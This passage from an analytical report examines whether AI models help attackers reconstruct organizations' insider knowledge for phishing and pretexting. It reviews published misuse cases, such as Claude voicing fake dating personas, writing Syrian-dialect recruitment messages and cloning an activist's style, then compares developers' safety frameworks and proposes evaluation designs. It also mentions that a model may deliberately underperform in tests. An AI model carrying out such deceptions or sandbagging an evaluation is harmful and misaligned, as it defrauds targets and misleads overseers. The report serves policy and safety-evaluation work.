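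Other cases show the same gap between collection and deception. An attacker linked to Iran compiled a roster of US personnel by aggregating the captions of public military photographs, but the purpose was to track and target naval forces. Another attacker linked to Iran used Claude to automate profiles of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. These profiles covered individuals, as in the phishing experiments.

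The case whose method most resembled reconstruction did not involve phishing. A user in China, who claimed to lead a three-person team of defense-intelligence writers, wanted to know which company supplied a component of a foreign microwave weapon. The supply chain had been deliberately obscured. The user had Claude trace the suppliers' ownership from published information, ranked the sources by credibility and gave each possible answer a probability. A careful attacker would have to do much the same with an organization chart. However, this research concerned relationships between companies, and Anthropic did not report whether the user identified the right supplier.

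### Cases of organizational impersonation

Anthropic's report describes no case of business email compromise, and the only case in its chapter on fraud did not involve impersonating an organization. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people. In two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. A model can evidently keep up a false identity in a large number of conversations at once, but a dating persona needs no knowledge of anyone's workplace.

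In the chapter on surveillance, attackers imitated products and individuals more than organizations. One Iranian attacker made fake login windows for well-known software and invented a Persian-language news brand. In the most relevant case, an operation aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit informants on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The operator knew no Arabic. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and checked the operator's texts for dialect, military terminology and psychological effect.

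Military terminology is a form of insider vocabulary, so this operator did use a model to sound more familiar with the targets' world. The terms may have come from public documents, from Claude's training, or from the conversations the operator had collected from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Anthropic reported that the operator offered payment for information about the units, but did not report that anyone supplied it.

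Real organizations appear most often in the chapter on influence operations, which were aimed at the public or an international body. An operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates created a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The operator also used the name of a Sudanese human rights group and wrote testimony for the United Nations. A human rights group's name and public style may be enough to convince outsiders, but its own staff would expect much more.

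Two of the influence cases also show where attackers got their knowledge of style and format. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used original design files to forge communications from the country's gendarmerie and defense ministry. The forgeries reproduced document conventions, but the operator could copy these from the files and did not need to infer them. In the other case, people linked to an Iranian opposition group had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's writing style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts did not realize what was happening. Few organizations publish thousands of their internal emails, so an attacker would rarely have as much material for copying a company's writing style.

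An impostor can also avoid the problem by keeping the organization vague. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to write to foreign suppliers about goods for Russian government and defense customers. In the emails, the buyer claimed to work in foreign outreach for an unnamed research organization. Without a name, a supplier can't check the claim against what it knows about the organization. This approach isn't available to an impostor who claims to be the target's colleague.

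### MITRE's catalog entry

MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalog of attack techniques that security teams use as a common reference. On March 25, 2026, it added *Query Public AI Services* (T1682), which covers attackers who use public AI services to research their targets. The purposes it lists include learning about an organization's structure and staff, and researching business relationships to develop plausible pretexts. MITRE already had an entry for searching websites directly, but it treats AI services separately because they can also combine and analyze public information at scale.

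The entry names two groups, Kimsuky and APT42. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, used language models to identify think tanks, government organizations and experts for spear phishing. The description of APT42 closely matches Google's account from February, so it should probably not count as a second, independent sighting. The catalog records which techniques attackers have used, but not how often or how successfully.

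According to MITRE ATT&CK, this activity is hard to detect because much of it takes place where the target cannot see it. Unlike the phone calls that Winkler and Dealy's testers made, a question to a chatbot cannot make an employee suspicious. MITRE therefore suggests that defenders focus on related stages of an attack, such as the first attempt to get into a system. It also considers the technique hard to prevent and advises against defenses that rely on single technical clues, such as a known malicious web address.

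The AI provider may be able to see the question, but cannot easily tell whether the person asking has an innocent reason.

### What threat reports leave out

A provider sees only the part of an operation that runs on its own models. Google has a wider view than most, because its May report also drew on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Attackers often divide their work among several AI tools. Temp.HEX used others besides Gemini, and the dating studio gave models from different companies separate jobs. Anthropic also found a developer of electronic warfare software in China who ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. Someone who does all their research with a model on their own hardware, as the team in Braunschweig did, leaves no record with any provider.

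The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. A fraudster who asks for the names of a firm's accounts staff and then sends one false invoice is neither notable nor novel. The absence of business email compromise from the report is therefore very weak evidence of how common it is. Readers also cannot use the share of published cases that involve organizational research to estimate how much of all misuse involves it.

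Careless attackers are probably also overrepresented in these reports. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions while talking to Claude. In a 2025 Google case, an attacker pasted in a script containing the address of its own control server, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Attackers who make fewer mistakes are less likely to appear in a report and may also be better at finding and checking information about a target.

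Commercial interests could also influence the selection. On the same day as its November 2026 report, Google published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a notice promoting Google's AI security product. Companies benefit from threats looking serious if they sell security products, and from their safeguards looking effective if they sell models. Anthropic did include some unflattering details. In the dating case, Claude stayed in character in nearly all the sampled conversations, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness.

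Outcomes are often unknown. Anthropic writes that once an influence operation goes live, the company can no longer see it and depends on public sources and other companies. When Anthropic bans an attacker early, it also cannot learn whether the deception would have worked. Its account of the testimony for the United Nations is inconsistent. Its summary of trends lists testimony delivered at a live session of the Human Rights Council, but in the case itself Anthropic cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience. Even where theft is certain, as with GTG-20006, the reader cannot tell which piece of research or which message led to the theft.

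The hardest thing to establish is what the same attackers would have done without AI. UNC2970's fake recruiters could have found job titles and salaries with a search engine. Anthropic judges that several of the operations it disrupted would previously have required teams of skilled people. That opinion is informed, but Anthropic had no comparable group working without a model. The operator who wrote to people in Syria seems a clearer case, because that person could not have written in Arabic without help, though an interpreter or ordinary translation software could have done part of the work. Only a controlled comparison could measure how much AI helped the attackers who asked about finance departments.

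## Whether AI safety frameworks should cover this capability

Threat reports describe the misuse of models that are already available. The large AI developers also run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, and use the results to decide on safeguards or release. A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities the developer looks for and usually sets thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer commits to adding safeguards or withholding the model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no threshold specifically for social engineering or for reconstructing an organization's insider knowledge.

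### What the frameworks cover

The three companies' main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google's current version dates from April 2026. Anthropic's took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version, but OpenAI was still rating a new model under the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1.

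Developers can follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it does this.

| Document | Nearest threshold | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Automated or large-scale cyberattacks | Part of a research category with no threshold |
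| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | High-impact cyberattacks | No level of its own, though an exploratory level for manipulation is related |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | None for cyberattacks | Outside the policy, which leaves other concerns mainly to the usage policy |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Three tiers for cyberattacks | No tier of its own; OpenAI handles manipulation mainly by monitoring after release |

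OpenAI's framework rates a model High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and gives two examples: automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model that made research on targets almost free might also qualify under this wording. But when OpenAI explained the High level in a later post, it described models that can break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. Research on a company's staff could contribute to such an intrusion, but ordinary invoice fraud would not count as one.

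OpenAI's framework mentions social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy", a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction, deceiving people where necessary. This is a research category, so OpenAI studies the capability and how to measure it but has set no threshold. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and now handles it through product usage rules and investigations of misuse.

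Google's cyber threshold covers help with preparing an attack as well as carrying it out, so reconnaissance can count toward it, but the model must add enough expected harm "at severe scale". Google's exploratory level for manipulation concerns models that change people's beliefs and behavior over the course of interactions with them. A model that phoned a company's staff and persuaded them to do something might come close to this level, but one that only gave an organization chart to an attacker who then wrote the email would not.

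Anthropic's scaling policy sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. The company uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and fraud against individual companies is far below that. A capability left out of the scaling policy can still be covered by other safeguards. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended both to cover new ways of breaking widely used encryption, although the scaling policy has no cyber threshold.

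Under the EU code, OpenAI's lowest cyber tier includes help equivalent to public resources and technical help with known attack methods. Most reconstruction of insider knowledge would presumably belong in that tier. OpenAI's harmful manipulation category mainly covers influence operations and elections. Other developers that follow the code may draw these lines differently.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

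In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a way to decide which parts of an attack deserve testing. They argue that the main danger is AI sharply reducing the skill or time an attack takes. Some stages have always needed scarce skills or a lot of time, which kept most people from attempting an attack. If AI makes such a stage easy or fast, more people can attack, and each of them can attack more often.

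They divide an attack into seven stages, using a scheme from the defense company Lockheed Martin:

1. Reconnaissance, or research on the target
2. Weaponization, or preparing the malicious software or message
3. Delivery
4. Exploitation of a weakness
5. Installation of software on the target's system
6. Command and control, or directing that software from outside
7. Actions on objectives, such as stealing data

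The team wants to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. It chose seven types of attack after examining more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. One type is phishing, and the team lists gathering information about the target ("individual, organization, or group") among the bottlenecks in phishing.

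Ten security experts at Google studied thirteen of the most damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, to see where the effort goes. They estimated how many days each stage would take a typical Google security expert without AI. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10 percent of the attack's total resources. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks, second only to weaponization, which was a bottleneck in nine. On average, reconnaissance accounted for 19 percent of the resources, or $44,800, which is about one month of an expert's time at the salary of $500,000 a year that the team assumed.

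Rodriguez and colleagues say these averages cover only the attacks in which the stage was a bottleneck. However, the shares for the seven stages add up to 100 percent, and four are below the 10 percent cutoff, so the averages probably cover all thirteen attacks.

The team picked these attacks for their impact, and few of them resemble invoice fraud. Their reconnaissance presumably included a lot of work on networks and software. If a model made all the reconnaissance free and changed nothing else, an attack would cost 19 percent less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.2 times as many. The effect on spear phishing could be much larger. When Heiding's team timed people doing the work by hand, research took 23 of the 34 minutes spent on each target. Removing only the research would let the same person write to about three times as many people in the same time.

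### What developers have tested

For the same paper, researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 unpublished security puzzles. Each required it to find a hidden piece of text within 30 commands, and it solved 11 of them. Its success rate was 11 percent in the group of skills that covers information gathering, 40 percent in avoiding detection and 6 percent in exploiting software flaws.

The 11 percent figure is a poor guide to reconstruction. The group combines open-source intelligence with technical work, but the reconnaissance techniques the researchers list are mostly technical, such as scanning systems and discovering network credentials. None involves working out who reports to whom. The researchers name research on organizations as a bottleneck in phishing, but they don't measure it separately. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also far behind the models of late 2026, so even the technical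 result is now mainly of historical interest. The team's general observation that evaluators paid a great deal of attention to software flaws and too little to reconnaissance may hold up better.

OpenAI's 2026 ratings also concern technical attacks. OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. A model could receive either rating without being able to deceive anyone, so the ratings do not show how well these models reconstruct an organization's insider knowledge.

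OpenAI's strongest models have already crossed its cyber thresholds because of their technical skills, and they require safeguards against misuse. Adding reconstruction of insider knowledge to the same thresholds would not change which of these models need safeguards, but it could change what the safeguards look for. A system built to catch people developing exploits may not flag someone who asks about a finance department.

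### Cheaper research and what search engines already do

One reason to cover reconstruction is that the work of researching each target has limited targeted fraud. If a model does that work for a few cents, smaller companies become worth attacking. Skeptics can reply that search engines already lead to the same staff profiles and job advertisements, so the model adds nothing new.

OpenAI's criteria help settle this disagreement. To qualify for a threshold, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is net new if the outcome was out of reach with the tools of about 2021, whether at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost. A thousand tailored frauds for the former price of ten could therefore count as net new, even if every fact in them came from an ordinary web page. Google likewise measures the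 added harm against a world without generative AI.

Search engines are therefore no reason to dismiss the capability, but they raise the standard of evidence. A chart that a model draws in half an hour shows uplift only if a person with a search engine would have needed much longer or made more mistakes. Trend Micro's demonstration did not include this comparison. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale, which they call throughput uplift. They distinguish this from capability uplift, which allows more people to carry out sophisticated attacks. Reconstruction may provide mostly throughput uplift, which could be enough for coverage under OpenAI's wording.

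Another weakness of the labor argument is that the main limit for many fraudsters may be turning access into money, which Herley considers the hard part of much online crime. If so, easier research would help criminals choose better victims without greatly increasing the number of frauds. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which step limits most fraudsters, and the answer probably differs between a lone criminal and an organized group.

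### Many small losses

The simplest reason to leave reconstruction out of the frameworks is that a single fraud is rarely a catastrophe. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and it uses other measures for lesser harms.

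Supporters of inclusion can point out that the combined losses from many attacks could be large, but the available evidence doesn't show that they would be catastrophic. IBM put the average cost of a breach involving voice or text-message phishing at $5.29 million. At that average, about 19,000 breaches would cost $100 billion, which is still below OpenAI's threshold. Only breaches that would not have happened without a model should count, and there is no good estimate of their number. Many frauds against small companies also cost far less than IBM's average.

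Some definitions make it hard for accumulated losses to count. In its document for the EU code and California law, OpenAI sets a much lower threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the harm must come from a single incident. Twenty thousand frauds of $50,000 each would total $1 billion, but each would fall far below the threshold. The single-incident rule makes sense for a power grid attack, where the harm happens all at once, but it is badly suited to a capability whose main effect may be to make small crimes more common.

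Unlike a catastrophe, accumulated losses also leave time to respond. If frauds increase over several months, companies can change how they approve payments, and AI providers can change their safeguards. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy reflects this difference. On manipulation, Google similarly advises against security measures that would seriously hold back innovation, since the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

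These are good reasons not to give reconstruction the same kind of threshold as biological weapons, but a framework can also have lower levels. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that its critical levels identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. In April 2026, Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe, with proportionate safeguards. So far they cover misalignment and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company says it may add others. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the critical and the tracked level for these weapons, so the two-level system is already in use. A tracked level for cyber-enabled fraud would avoid the objection that each incident is too small, though Google would still have to define what counts as significant.

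### Reconstruction as a step in a larger intrusion

The objection about the size of the harm is weaker when a pretext enables a larger attack. An impostor who persuades an employee to reveal a password may cause little direct loss but give a spy or an extortionist access to a whole network. In such cases, the frameworks should assess reconstruction by the damage from the entire attack.

Reconstruction does not necessarily need its own threshold. A test of whether a model can carry out a whole attack would also reflect what its research on the target contributes, as long as the test gives the model a reason to do that research. Many technical tests may not give it one. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend test environments that include simulated user behavior, but the challenges they ran were about exploiting flaws, evading detection and attacking simulated networks. If a test has no staff to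 deceive, the model has to break in through the software, so its skill at pretexting does not affect the result.

A purely technical test could lead a developer to underestimate a model. If the model failed to get into a well-protected network, the developer might conclude that it is below the threshold. The same model might have succeeded against a real company by working out who runs the help desk and posing as a new employee. OpenAI's description of Long-range Autonomy allows for this by including social engineering where an attack requires it. The best response to the intrusion argument is probably to add simulated employees and realistic public traces to tests of whole attacks. The existing cyber thresholds could then stay as they are.

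### Requests that look like ordinary research

Salespeople, investors, job applicants, recruiters and journalists all ask how companies are organized, so a model that refused such questions would inconvenience many lawful users to stop a few attackers.

Even a quite accurate filter could block far more harmless requests than harmful ones if attackers are rare among the people asking. Suppose that a provider receives 100,000 requests about the structure of companies, 100 of them from attackers, and that a filter catches 90 percent of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the others. It would stop 90 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless requests for every harmful one. These numbers are invented and the real proportions are unknown. A filter might also do better if it looked at a user's whole conversation instead of one request.

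Blocking attackers might do little to stop them, because they could return to a search engine or run a model on their own hardware, as the researchers in Braunschweig did. Google and Anthropic both acknowledge this problem in general terms. Google writes that some safeguards have much less social value if other developers do not adopt them, and Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Reconstruction is an especially clear example because it needs no rare equipment or secret data, and small models can already do parts of it.

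This is a strong case against routine refusals but a weaker one against testing, which doesn't affect users. OpenAI and Google already test for cyber capabilities, even though those are also useful to both attackers and defenders. Setting a threshold need not lead to refusals either, since OpenAI also lists monitoring and access for trusted users among its possible safeguards. Trusted access would be awkward here, however, because a provider can verify a few thousand security professionals but can hardly vet everyone who might want to know who runs a company's purchasing department.

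### Threshold, measurement or monitoring

Developers have three realistic options, which they can combine. They could set a threshold that a model must not cross without new safeguards, publish measurements without a threshold, or rely on monitoring after release.

A threshold has the advantage of committing the developer before there is commercial pressure to release a finished model, but nobody knows where to set one for reconstruction. A model that gets 70 percent of reporting lines right might be useless to one attacker but sufficient for another who needs only the name of the person who approves payments. No published research connects the accuracy of a reconstruction to the success of a fraud. A developer might find that all its current models had crossed a low threshold, and it would have no evidence that models below a high one were safe. A threshold would also have little effect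 if attackers could get the same answers from another company's model.

Publishing measurements would require less certainty. A developer would test how accurately each major model reconstructs organizations' insider knowledge, compare that with what people can do using ordinary search, and report the results with its other safety tests. OpenAI's research categories come close to this, since the company commits to developing threat models and evaluations for them and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. A capability qualifies only if it could cause or contribute to severe harm, and reconstruction could do so as part of a larger intrusion.

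Test results would help the organizations that attackers might target. If models can usually infer reporting lines but not internal reference numbers, then knowing the boss's name is weak evidence that a caller is an insider. Testing several generations of models would also show whether the ability is improving and whether the gain is in speed or in new knowledge. Criminals could use published scores to choose a model, but they can also choose one by trying the models themselves. The more serious drawback is that a developer could publish a worrying result and then do nothing about it.

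Monitoring shows a provider how people actually use a model, and it can reveal patterns that no single request would, such as one account asking for the finance staff of 500 unrelated companies. The provider can act against that account without restricting everyone else. It can also change its rules for a specific kind of misuse much faster than it could agree on a threshold. But a provider that relies only on monitoring learns about misuse after it has begun and cannot see models that run elsewhere. It also usually cannot tell whether the model's answers were right, which a test against ground truth can establish.

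On present evidence, published measurements combined with monitoring are a better choice than a release threshold. The main uncertainties are whether models can infer things that a patient searcher would miss, and whether research is what limits the number of frauds. The case for a lower-level threshold like Google's tracked levels would be much stronger if tests showed a large advantage over ordinary search and investigators traced a growing number of successful frauds to that advantage. Those findings would also give developers some basis for deciding where to set the threshold.

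## How the capability could be measured

Researchers could build the missing test of reconstruction without deceiving anyone. They would need an organization, a collection of its public traces, and an answer key. The model would see only the traces, and the researchers would compare its answers with the key.

### An invented organization or a consenting one

Testing with an invented organization is safer than testing with a real one. The researchers first decide who reports to whom, what staff call things and how internal requests look. They then write the job advertisements, staff profiles and reports that such an organization might publish. They keep these in a closed collection with its own search tool, because invented profiles on the real web could mislead people.

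Because the researchers plant the traces themselves, they know whether a fact in the answer key is stated in a single trace or can only be inferred from several. The key should also include some facts that the traces don't reveal, so that a correct answer about them can only be a guess.

*ENTLORE* (Zheng, Wu and Liu, 2026) sorts questions in a similar way. It uses 907 questions and 2,341 documents from a real organization, with the identifying details replaced. The hardest questions concern relationships that no document states. For example, one report might show that an engineer worked on a module, and other documents that the module belonged to a project, so the model has to infer that the engineer contributed to the project.

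Zheng and colleagues tried eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with several ways of searching the documents. The best method for each kind of question averaged 63 percent when one document stated the answer, 53 percent when the model had to combine stated facts, and 36 percent when the relationship was unstated. Even when given the right documents, the models missed 30 percent of the questions about unstated relationships. An outsider would not have these internal documents, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a model could work from public traces, but they suggest that a test should score stated and inferred facts separately.

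A real organization that consents would provide more realistic traces. Its own staff could score the reconstruction, so it would not have to share the answer key. However, the organization cannot consent on behalf of the employees whose profiles the model reads. The test should therefore cover roles and procedures, leave out private details, and involve no contact with employees. Organizations that volunteer may also be unusually careful about what they publish, which would make the model look less capable than it is.

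### LEGION's simulated companies

In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) show how researchers can define a company by an explicit organization graph, a map of its people, departments and reporting lines. The team, from Legion Security, built it to test defenders. In the test, an AI agent receives a security alert, searches the modeled company's internal logs and reports what the attacker did.

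One of the simulated companies, Meridian Healthcare Partners, has about 300 employees in 13 departments. A configuration file sets the size of each department and the manager for each job title. For example, medical directors report to the chief medical officer, who reports to the chief executive. The simulator generates about 600,000 events, such as logins and emails, and hides an attack among them. Across 74 attack scenarios, the agents found 82 to 88 percent of the technical clues, such as the attacker's web addresses, but only 61 to 72 percent of the clues they reported were real.

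These results concern agents that investigated attacks and could read internal records. To test reconstruction, researchers could keep the organization graph as the answer key and replace the logs with public traces. At Meridian, the same title always has the same kind of boss, so a model that knew how hospitals usually work could guess much of the structure without reading anything about the company. Researchers would also have to add exceptions, such as a temporary manager or an employee with two bosses.

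LEGION also contains harmless events that look like attacks, such as logins by traveling employees. The equivalents in a reconstruction test would be outdated profiles, inflated job titles and people with similar names. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of these harmless events, the share of one agent's reported clues that were real fell only from 69 to 67 percent. The number of misleading items may therefore matter less than how hard they are to recognize.

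Other projects could supply parts of such a test. *ProfileFoundry* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) generated 100,000 fictional adults with links to relatives and to 52,491 employers, but researchers would still have to write the web pages. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) describes software that generates a complete fictional company from its industry, size, business model, applications and a random number. Changing the number produces a new company, so researchers could use a different company for every test. The developers had no matching real company to compare the result with.

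### Precision and recall

Two scores describe how accurate a reconstruction is:

- Precision is the share of the proposed facts that are right.
- Recall is the share of the true facts that the model found.

Suppose the answer key for the invented company Harrow Pumps contains 40 reporting lines. A model proposes 36, of which 27 are right. Its precision is 27/36, or 75 percent, and its recall is 27/40, or 67.5 percent. If the model had proposed only its ten highest-confidence lines and all were right, its precision would be 100 percent and its recall 25 percent. An attacker who needs one reliable detail might prefer the shorter list.

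When a model answers that it lacks the information, it loses recall but keeps its precision. The search method can affect how often this happens. In Zheng and colleagues' test, when the model used a simple keyword search, 53 percent of its failed answers about unstated relationships said that the information was missing. When it used a more elaborate method that first mapped the connections between documents, 6 percent did.

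Structure, vocabulary and document conventions need separate scores because an average can hide a weakness in one of them. A model that scored 70 percent on structure, 50 percent on vocabulary and 10 percent on conventions would average 43 percent, despite getting most of the conventions wrong. For vocabulary, the model should give both a term and its meaning, since an impostor who misuses an abbreviation may sound less like a colleague than one who avoids it. For document conventions, the answer key could list the usual channel for a request, its format, the pattern of its reference numbers and the approvals it needs.

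Recall also depends on which terms the researchers include in the answer key. No key can include every term an organization uses, so the researchers should choose the terms before the test, preferably with help from people who know which ones outsiders rarely hear.

### Comparison groups

Accuracy alone does not measure uplift, because a person with a search engine might do just as well. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools, people who also have AI, and AI working alone. For Harrow Pumps, the results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

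| Group | Time | Lines proposed | Lines right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 8 hours | 25 | 24 | 96% | 60% |
| Search with model | 1 hour | 30 | 27 | 90% | 67.5% |
| Model alone | 10 minutes | 36 | 27 | 75% | 67.5% |

The person with only a search engine found three correct lines an hour and the person with the model found 27, but recall rose only from 60 to 67.5 percent. The model alone found as many correct lines as the person who used it, who only removed six of its nine mistakes. An attacker who could tolerate that many mistakes could use the model alone and repeat the process for a thousand companies.

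Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. In the Harrow Pumps example, the ratio is 9 for speed and about 1.1 for recall. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might raise a safety concern, so the Harrow Pumps result would look worrying if measured by speed but not by recall.

Neither ratio shows whether the model revealed anything new. The 27 lines might include all 24 that the searcher found, or only 15 of them and 12 others. Researchers need to compare the individual lines and give some searchers much longer than eight hours to see whether they find the rest. They also need many searchers, because even if none of ten people found a particular line, as many as a quarter of all searchers might still be able to find it.

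It is hard to keep the search-only group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, points out that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that participants may use a chatbot after hours. A closed collection solves the first problem because the researchers control the search tool, and supervised sessions would help with the second. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends fixing the model version, since an update halfway through would change what the study measures.

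Researchers should randomly assign people to work with or without a model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a set of security tests from Meta (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), includes a study in which 62 employees attempted one hacking challenge without a model and then a similar one with Llama 3 405B. Novices completed 22 percent more stages with the model, and experts 6 percent fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because everyone used the model second, the novices may have improved by learning from the first challenge.

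### How many companies and people

A difference of three reporting lines at one company could easily be due to chance. Errors at a single company also tend to occur together, so adding more companies would help more than adding more lines from Harrow Pumps. If the gain in recall varies between companies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 35 companies for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gain of 7.5 points. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95 percent chance in safety research, where missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, and that would require about 55 companies.

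*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends, based on trial runs, that uplift studies describe in detail how AI changes people's work and not seek statistical power. That advice suits laboratory work, where each participant is expensive and success is hard to define. Reconstructing insider knowledge is cheaper to test, and correct reporting lines are easy to count, so there is little reason to give up statistical power. Observing participants would still be useful, for instance to find out whether they check the model's answers or just copy them.

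Studies with people can take months, and developers may release several new models in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier studies to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and repeating the human study when the predicted uplift is worrying. A developer could similarly run the model-alone test on every release. The predictions would be unreliable until researchers had completed several human studies with different models.

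### Why accuracy and persuasion need separate tests

If a test counted only clicks or replies, a model that had become a better writer would seem to have become better at reconstructing insider knowledge. An email can be persuasive even if its organization chart is wrong, and an accurate chart may add nothing to an email that would have worked anyway. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues scored phishing emails separately for fidelity to the target's data and for persuasiveness.

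Testing accuracy first also avoids unnecessary deception, because participants only have to describe an organization, as a recruiter or market analyst might. If models proved accurate, researchers could then use a consenting employer's phishing training to test whether the inferred details make a request more believable.

Meta's 2024 phishing test measured only persuasion. Wan and colleagues used one model to create fictional victims, each with a job, interests and a cultural background. A second model tried to persuade the victim to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment, while a third played the victim. A model judged 250 conversations for each attacker, and four people rated a small sample on a five-point scale. The human raters gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53.

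The human and automated ratings correlated closely (0.89). This supports using a model to judge how persuasive a conversation looks, but it does not show that a real employee would have opened the attachment. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports success rates of 24 percent for the 70B version of Llama 3 and 14 percent for the much larger 405B version. The 70B version also played the victim and the judge, so it may have responded best to arguments like its own. None of the attackers had to research an organization.

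Meta has since replaced the suite with CyberSecEval 4, which keeps the phishing tests and adds a test of repairing software flaws. It also adds *CyberSOCEval*, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malicious software. In Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, models still play both victim and judge. Its April 2026 results cover only three of the 100 phishing conversations for each model, and ten days later the developers fixed a fault that had recorded some unreadable verdicts as zeros. The published scores are therefore of little use for comparing models. Field experiments with real recipients are now much better evidence of persuasion. The suite still doesn't test whether models can reconstruct insider knowledge.

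### Simulated victims

Using simulated victims is cheap and harms nobody. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked how closely twelve models reproduced the results of 15 studies of real people. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. In the behavior tests, none of which involved phishing, a simulation would score 50 if the change that had influenced real people had no effect on it. Some set-ups scored above 95 on particular tests, but researchers would need data from real people to know which set-up to trust.

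*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) relies on simulated victims and acknowledges that they may lack real people's emotional responses and contextual knowledge. Contextual knowledge is especially important for pretexting. A simulated accountant can spot a wrong reporting line only if the researchers have told it the right one, so the result could depend largely on what they tell each simulated employee.

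### Memory, tidy traces and refusals

A model may already know from its training data how a famous company is organized. Researchers can check for this by asking the same questions without supplying any traces. When Zheng and colleagues did this, their models correctly answered less than 1 percent of the questions with stated answers and 8 percent of those about unstated relationships, presumably by guessing. For an invented company, researchers could tell the model only the industry and size to measure how much of its score comes from knowing what typical companies look like.

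Memorization does not always invalidate the test, because an attacker can also use what a model has memorized. Lermen and colleagues make this point about social media posts in training data. However, a high score for a famous bank may not predict how well the model would do on a pump manufacturer that is absent from its training data.

Invented companies have the opposite weakness, since their traces may be too consistent. Researchers could check for this by testing the same models on both invented companies and real ones that consent. Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison, asking 176 questions about their organization's original documents and about anonymized versions. Methods that were given the right documents did best on both versions, but the order of the others changed, perhaps partly because the team had also translated the documents from Chinese. An invented company might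 likewise reveal large differences between models but not small ones.

A test can underestimate a model's ability if the model refuses to answer. When Lermen and colleagues asked an agent to identify 33 scientists from interview transcripts, they judged nine answers right and two wrong. They counted the other 22 as "refusals or abstentions", so a reader cannot tell how often the agent was unable to answer rather than unwilling. A reconstruction test should record the two separately. For the phishing test, Wan and colleagues used versions of Llama 3 without the usual safety training. A developer could test a version like this to measure what the model can do, and the released version to measure what users can get from it. Vaccaro and colleagues write that a model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which is harder to detect than an open refusal.

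### What to publish
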